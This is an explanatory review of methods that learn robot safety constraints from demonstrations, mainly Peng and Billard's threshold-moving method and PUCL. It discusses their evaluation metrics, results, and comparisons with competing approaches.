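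Their alternative is to learn a model of the robot's motion from the safe demonstrations and use it to generate nearby trajectories with higher rewards. These serve as artificial infeasible data, so the robot never has to carry them out. The method still infers that a trajectory is infeasible from its higher reward, but the result now also depends on the accuracy of the motion model, which was trained only on safe behavior.

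### Results in three environments

Peng and Billard tested their method in three simulated environments. All demonstrations came from a reinforcement learning agent that knew the true rule.

| Environment | Task | Rule to infer | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | A point robot follows a circle of radius 10 | Stay between walls at x = −6 and x = 6 | 20, of 150 steps each |
| Point-Obstacle | A point robot reaches a target | Avoid an obstacle made of a rectangle and a circle | 6, of 175 steps each |
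| Ant-Wall | A four-legged robot with a 27-dimensional state covers as much distance as possible | Stay on one side of a wall at x = −3 | 45, of 500 steps each |

The experiments compared the full method, the method without memory replay, and MECL, with five runs each. They measured how accurate the learned constraint was and how often the policy broke the true rule. In both point environments, the full method learned a more accurate constraint than MECL, its policy broke the rule less often, and its results varied less between runs. In Ant-Wall, the final difference was small, probably because a single flat wall is easy to learn, but the full method's policy ended with no violations. The results appear as curves, so the exact size of the differences is hard to determine.

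Memory replay helped most in Point-Obstacle, where the accuracy of the constraint otherwise kept oscillating after about two million training steps. Replay made little difference in Ant-Wall. Even with replay, parts of the Point-Obstacle constraint stayed wrong, which Peng and Billard attribute to the demonstrations being few and covering only part of the space.

These results give less evidence about the effect of moving the threshold. The method differs from MECL in its loss, threshold, filter and replay, and the experiment removes only the replay. Peng and Billard also tuned the new method's threshold for each environment but kept MECL's at 0.5. They draw the boundary at both thresholds for one Point-Obstacle network, but they don't report how much moving the threshold improves accuracy.

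### When policy reward misjudges a constraint

Many papers judge a constraint network by training a policy under it and measuring the policy's reward and violations. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) measures the probability that a trajectory breaks the rule and the reward collected before the first violation. Both measures depend on how well the policy trained as well as on the constraint network.

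Peng and Billard show how misleading this can be by rerunning Anwar and colleagues' code on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that must stay out of the region beyond x = −3. In the rerun, MECL's constraint network and an ordinary binary classifier were about equally accurate. In the original experiment, MECL's policy reached the expert's level and the policy trained with the classifier did much worse, which the original paper took as evidence that MECL learns better constraints.

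The difference came from how the policies trained. Both used a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises for as long as the policy's cost exceeds a budget. The cost depends on 1 − ζ(s), and the budget was zero. Where the policy and the expert behave alike, the binary classifier's ideal score is 0.5, so even a perfect copy of the expert has a cost well above zero. The multiplier kept rising, and the policy gave up reward to reduce a cost that it couldn't eliminate. With MECL, the opposing updates cancel in those states and the regularizer can move ζ toward 1, where the cost is zero. (The paper prints ζ(s) = 0 here, but it seems to mean zero cost.)

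Peng and Billard then counted a state as infeasible only if the classifier scored it below 0.2. The multiplier leveled off, and the policy's reward eventually matched MECL's. This is the paper's best evidence for moving the threshold, although the change improved the policy's training rather than the accuracy of the constraint.

An unavoidable cost in ordinary states might also explain another of Anwar and colleagues' results. They transferred constraints learned on a four-legged robot to a point robot and to a robot with two disabled legs. Under the binary classifier's constraint, the new agents never broke the rule but earned less reward than an agent that ignored it. Anwar and colleagues concluded that the classifier forbids too much. Peng and Billard didn't rerun this test, and their case study covers only one robot and one flat wall, so it doesn't show that the two losses work equally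 well for more complicated rules.

### What IoU measures

Peng and Billard evaluate the learned constraint directly using intersection over union (IoU). They sample points uniformly from the state space, count those that are both truly infeasible and classified as infeasible, and divide by the number that are either. If 100 sampled points are truly infeasible, 120 are classified as infeasible, and 80 are both, the IoU is 80/140 = 0.57.

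IoU reflects both the shape and the position of the learned region, and it depends less directly on the policy's training than reward does. It is also more informative than accuracy when the forbidden region is small. If 5% of the space is forbidden, a network that classifies nothing as forbidden is 95% accurate but has an IoU of 0.

However, IoU doesn't distinguish dangerous errors from cautious ones. A network that finds only half of the forbidden region has an IoU of 0.5, and so does one that forbids the whole region plus an equal area of safe space. Peng and Billard acknowledge that direct comparisons also count all infeasible states equally, although those near the boundary matter more, so they report the violation rate as well. For a robot with many joints, uniform sampling also includes many poses that the robot would never adopt.

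Both measures require the true rule, so these experiments add artificial rules to simulators. Even when the true rule is known, a perfect IoU may be the wrong target. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, constraint inference recovers all the states from which breaking the rule is inevitable, not just the states that break it. An expert avoids both kinds of state, so safe demonstrations don't reveal the difference between them.

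For example, if the forbidden strip is 20 cm wide and an arm moving toward it at full speed needs 5 cm to stop, the arm must start braking 5 cm before the edge. The correct region to avoid at that speed is therefore 25 cm wide, and its IoU with the strip is only 0.8. The difference matters little for Peng and Billard's point robots, which set their velocity directly and can stop at once, but it could matter for the four-legged robot. The region also depends on the machine that produced the demonstrations, so a constraint network learned from a light arm would be too permissive for a heavier one that needs 10 cm to stop.

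## Learning a safety constraint by first selecting probably unsafe states

Moving the threshold relies on SCAR, so the expert and the policy have to visit the allowed states in similar proportions. They rarely do when the expert goes around the forbidden side of the tray and the policy cuts across it. Peng and Billard (2024) drop this assumption in their second paper (*IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*). Their method, PUCL (positive-unlabeled constraint learning), first selects policy states that are very probably infeasible, then trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the demonstrations.

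PUCL instead relies on separability and smoothness, the usual assumptions of two-step methods. Peng and Billard consider only rules that clearly allow or forbid each state. The distance between two states must also reflect whether the rule treats them alike.

### The two steps

The training loop, with its known reward, policy filter and memory replay, is much the same as in the first method. The constraint update is new:

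1. For each policy state s, compute the mean distance to its k nearest demonstrated states, S(s) = (1/k) · Σ dist(s, s′).
2. Select the states with S(s) above a threshold d_r as *reliable infeasible* data.
3. Expand this set by adding, from each rollout, the state closest to it.
4. Train ζ(s) with the demonstrations as positives and the selected and stored states as negatives, and classify a state as infeasible if its score is 0.5 or less.

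Peng and Billard recommend a k between 1 and 3, because neighboring frames of a demonstration are nearly identical. Policy states close to a demonstration usually get no label and are excluded from the loss. This avoids the baseline's conflicting updates on shared states.

Step 3 is for demonstrations that run close to the true boundary. Step 2 can't select the forbidden states just across the boundary because they are within d_r of a demonstration. The expansion assumes that every rollout passing the policy filter breaks the rule somewhere. If the expert took a slightly inefficient path, a safe rollout can also pass, and one of its states may end up in the infeasible set.

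The printed loss has a minus sign where it needs a plus, so minimizing it would push the scores of infeasible states toward 1. The printed expansion formula would return a state already in the set, at distance zero, so the search has to exclude states in the set. The filter, which keeps a rollout if (1 − δ) times its return is at least the demonstration's, has the same problem with negative returns as the first method's filter. In the 3D task below, the reward is minus the path length and δ is 0.03, so the filter would admit paths up to 3% longer than the expert's.

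### A small example

Suppose the arm has to move the banana 60 cm along the edge of the tray, from (0, 0) to (0.6, 0), and can't reach past the edge. The expert moves in a straight line to (0.3, 0.24) and then in another to the goal. The policy goes straight along the edge. Both trajectories have a state at every 10 cm of progress along the edge. Here k is 1, and d_r is 0.12, the value in Peng and Billard's 2D task.

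| Policy state | Distance to nearest demonstrated state | Selected as infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.08 | no |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.13 | yes |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.19 | yes |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.13 | yes |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.08 | no |

The start and the goal are at distance zero. The expansion then adds either (0.1, 0) or (0.5, 0), which are equally close to the selected states.

Whether this is right depends on the obstacle on the tray. Only the middle state is forbidden if the obstacle is a thin partition extending from the edge to (0.3, 0.24), but all five states are forbidden if it is a solid triangular block filling the whole area between the edge and the expert's path. The expert's path is the shortest legal one in both cases, so we can't tell from the demonstration which obstacle is there. Before the expansion, a d_r of 0.15 would select only the middle state, and a d_r of 0.05 would select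 all five.

### Why many constraints fit the same demonstrations

Peng and Billard describe d_r as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region, and they acknowledge that infinitely many constraints can fit the same data. Repeating the same demonstration wouldn't narrow these down, but one from another starting point might, because a single safe state inside the triangle would rule out the solid block.

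Part of the constraint is well determined even in the example. A path that follows the expert but cuts the corner just below (0.3, 0.24) is shorter, so something in that small area must be forbidden. The evidence is weaker further from the expert's path, where a forbidden state could be almost anywhere along the policy's route. Yet the distance rule labels the distant states and skips the nearby ones, and the expansion recovers only one state per rollout.

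Other methods resolve the ambiguity differently. According to Liu and colleagues, constraint inference usually assumes a known reward and looks for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. In the example, that would favor the thin partition. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* can identify part of the forbidden region that is guaranteed to be unsafe if its assumptions hold. Both approaches can miss forbidden states.

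Without a known reward, the expert's behavior has even more possible explanations, because the expert may prefer to stay away from the edge. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) raises this problem and suggests that an inefficient expert would lead its method to a different constraint that makes the inefficient behavior look optimal.

### When the dimensions have different units

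In the tray example, d_r is a length in meters. A walking robot's state also includes angles and speeds, which can't be meaningfully added to meters. For such cases, Peng and Billard pool the demonstrations with the policy's states and rescale each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then take a chosen percentage of the policy states, starting with those furthest from the demonstrations.

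They applied this to HalfCheetah, the two-legged robot with a wall at x = −3, using its full 18-dimensional state. They guessed that about 80% of an unconstrained policy's states were infeasible, which gave a d_r of 2.6. This guess is an estimate of 1 − η for that policy, so setting d_r this way still requires estimating the class prior.

Standardizing the dimensions doesn't make them equally relevant. The cheetah's rule depends only on its x position, but a difference of 0.61 standard deviations in each of the 18 dimensions also gives a distance of 2.6. The distance rule could therefore select a state because the cheetah's stride is unusual, even though its position is allowed. With 30 demonstrations, PUCL still had the highest IoU of the four methods compared and the second-lowest *unsafe rate*, the share of steps that break the true rule. Other distance measures worked about as well once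 their thresholds were adjusted.

### Two ways to produce the policy

The loop needs a policy that seeks reward and avoids the forbidden region learned so far. *Constrained reinforcement learning* trains a network with an automatically adjusted penalty for infeasible states. It suits complicated robots and rewards, but training is slow and can be unstable.

*Dynamical system modulation* (DSM) needs no such training. It starts with a simple velocity command, here straight toward the goal, and multiplies it by a matrix built from ζ(s). At the learned boundary, this matrix cancels the part of the velocity that points into the forbidden region and doubles the part that runs along the boundary, so the arm slides around the region. DSM works only if the controller can directly set the velocity of every state dimension, as it can when the state is the position of a robot's hand.

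In theory, DSM never enters the learned forbidden region. The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the true forbidden region that the network has missed, and it assumes continuous motion. With the printed formula, the speed toward the boundary is still 80% of normal at ζ = 0.51 and falls to half only at ζ = 0.50001, so a controller that moves in discrete steps could cross the boundary.

### Results on position and speed limits

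In the 2D reaching task, a robot's hand had to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle made of two ellipses, and PUCL learned from four demonstrations. The 3D version had tall cylinders as obstacles and ten demonstrations. The demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents that knew the true constraint. Over ten runs per task, PUCL learned a more accurate constraint than the maximum-entropy baseline, MECL, and PUCL's unsafe rate ended near zero.

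A variant of PUCL selected states that were unlikely under a statistical model of the expert's behavior, instead of distant states. It did worse than PUCL, possibly because a few demonstrations aren't enough to fit such a model. The comparison also included a classifier that was trained with every policy state labeled infeasible and used a threshold of 0.5. The comparison didn't include Peng and Billard's earlier method, which moves that threshold, so the experiments don't show which of their two methods is better.

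Another test concerned speed. The robot could move at up to 0.58 m/s in each direction, but the expert stayed below 0.48 m/s in x and 0.19 m/s in z. With 30 demonstrations and d_r = 0.01, PUCL reached an average IoU of 0.87 over eight runs, compared with 0.77 for MECL.

The IoU values look better than they are, because the stricter limits rule out 73% of the original velocity range. If the test points cover that range evenly, a network that forbids every velocity has an IoU of 0.73. The unsafe rates differ more clearly, at 3.5% for PUCL and 28.1% for MECL. Even with PUCL, though, the robot broke the speed limit about once every 29 steps.

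### A low unsafe rate from an oversized constraint

Peng and Billard compared the two kinds of policy on the 3D task, with 15 runs each. *Recall* is the share of truly infeasible points that the network forbids, and *precision* is the share of forbidden points that are truly infeasible.

| | Constrained RL | DSM |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Recall | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 42.1% |
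| Unsafe rate | 0.47% | 0.15% |
| Training time | 13.4 min | 4.7 min |

For every 100 truly infeasible points, the constrained RL version forbids 94 and also forbids 104 safe points. The DSM version forbids all 100, along with 137 safe points. A policy that avoids a region twice as large as necessary will rarely break the true rule, so the low unsafe rates don't show that the network learned the shape of the cylinders.

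The small number of demonstrations probably explains much of the excess. With d_r = 0.03, step 2 selects any policy state more than 3 cm from every demonstration as infeasible, even if there is no cylinder nearby. Ten separate demonstration paths, each a meter long, would exclude only about 0.03 cubic meters from selection.

Near a person, wrongly forbidding safe states is better than missing unsafe ones. But it can make paths longer or block a goal altogether, and neither IoU nor the unsafe rate measures those effects. Raising d_r would shrink the forbidden region but might miss part of a cylinder. Peng and Billard found that the results depend fairly strongly on d_r. On a real robot, where the true rule isn't available for tuning, a person could label some policy states at different distances from the demonstrations and use those labels to choose d_r.

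### What transfer to new goals shows

An explicit constraint can be reused with a different reward. Peng and Billard used DSM to learn a region around four cups, then shifted the starting points and goals without retraining the constraint. The policy still avoided the cups.

This shows that the network had learned more than the demonstrated paths. However, the cups stayed in place, and the network took only positions as input, so it would keep forbidding the same places if someone moved a cup. The result also lacks measurements of accuracy or path length, and an oversized forbidden region would pass the same test. The network could wrongly forbid a goal far from all the demonstrations.

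Transfer to another robot is harder because the learned region depends on how quickly the first robot could stop or turn. Qadri and colleagues show that the direction of transfer matters. A constraint learned from an agile robot can work for a sluggish one if the new policy plans ahead for its slower movements. DSM doesn't plan ahead in this way. A constraint learned from a sluggish robot makes an agile one avoid states from which it could easily escape.

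Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several different robots and keeping only the region that all the constraints forbid. The laboratory behind PUCL is also working on the problem through an EPFL student project announced in May 2026, *Knowledge Transfer Between Robots*. The project aims to separate rules of the task, such as not dropping an object, from limits of one robot's body, such as its top speed. According to the announcement, doing this from demonstrations alone is an open problem.

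### Competing methods

The closest recent competitor is Zhang and colleagues' Counterfactual KKT, which generates its infeasible examples with a learned motion model. It randomly changes the expert's actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and keeps the predicted paths that earn more reward than the expert's actions. The comparison includes an estimate of the future reward from the last predicted state, so that a path that earns reward early but ends in a bad state doesn't look good. A second part of the loss uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that hold at the best solution of a constrained problem. Roughly, they imply that if the expert could have earned more reward by changing course slightly, a constraint must have prevented it.

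With a perfectly optimal expert and exact predictions, every selected path violates the constraint at least once. Zhang and colleagues' method can't identify which state is responsible, so it raises the network's average danger score over the whole path. This relies on most states along a selected path being infeasible, which they report was largely true in their tests. PUCL instead uses distance to choose individual states.

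| Method | Reward | Model of the robot's motion | Source of infeasible examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUCL | Known | Not needed | Policies that may break the rule during training |
| *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* | Known | Known in advance | Higher-reward paths sampled using the model |
| ICSDICE, the main offline baseline | Recorded in the log | Not needed | A log that may contain violations |
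| Counterfactual KKT | Known and differentiable | Learned from the demonstrations | Higher-reward paths predicted by the model |

Zhang and colleagues compared Counterfactual KKT with ICSDICE but not with PUCL. In four simulated mazes, Counterfactual KKT had an average IoU of 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE. Zhang and colleagues classified the highest-scoring 15% of each maze as unsafe for every method, so these IoUs can't be compared with PUCL's. The IoUs measure whether a method puts the forbidden region in the right place, but not whether it estimates the region's size correctly, and estimating size was PUCL's main weakness in the 3D task. On five simulated robots, Counterfactual KKT had 35% to 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE.

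They also show how much it helps to know the form of the constraint. For the cheetah, they specified that the constraint was a flat wall and used a related method to estimate its position from a single demonstration. The estimate was −2.98, and the true position was −3. For a four-legged robot with a wall at the same position, the estimate was −2.05, so one demonstration isn't always enough.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the ambiguity by repeatedly requesting demonstrations between start and goal states for which the expert's path should reduce uncertainty about the constraint. In the tray example, a useful demonstration would start inside the possible triangular block, if the expert could safely begin there. The expert must be available during training, whereas PUCL can work with old recordings.

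PUCL cannot learn rules that depend on the order of events, such as reaching over the tray only after the person has stepped back. Under such a rule, the same position is sometimes allowed and sometimes forbidden, so no classifier of positions alone can represent it. *ILCL* (2025) learns constraints on the order and timing of events and tests them in new environments, on tasks that include wiping a surface and inserting a peg.

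A team that needs only a safe policy may not need a separate constraint. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) trains a policy directly to follow the constraints shown in the demonstrations. But PUCL's separate network lets an engineer plot the forbidden region and check it before the robot moves.
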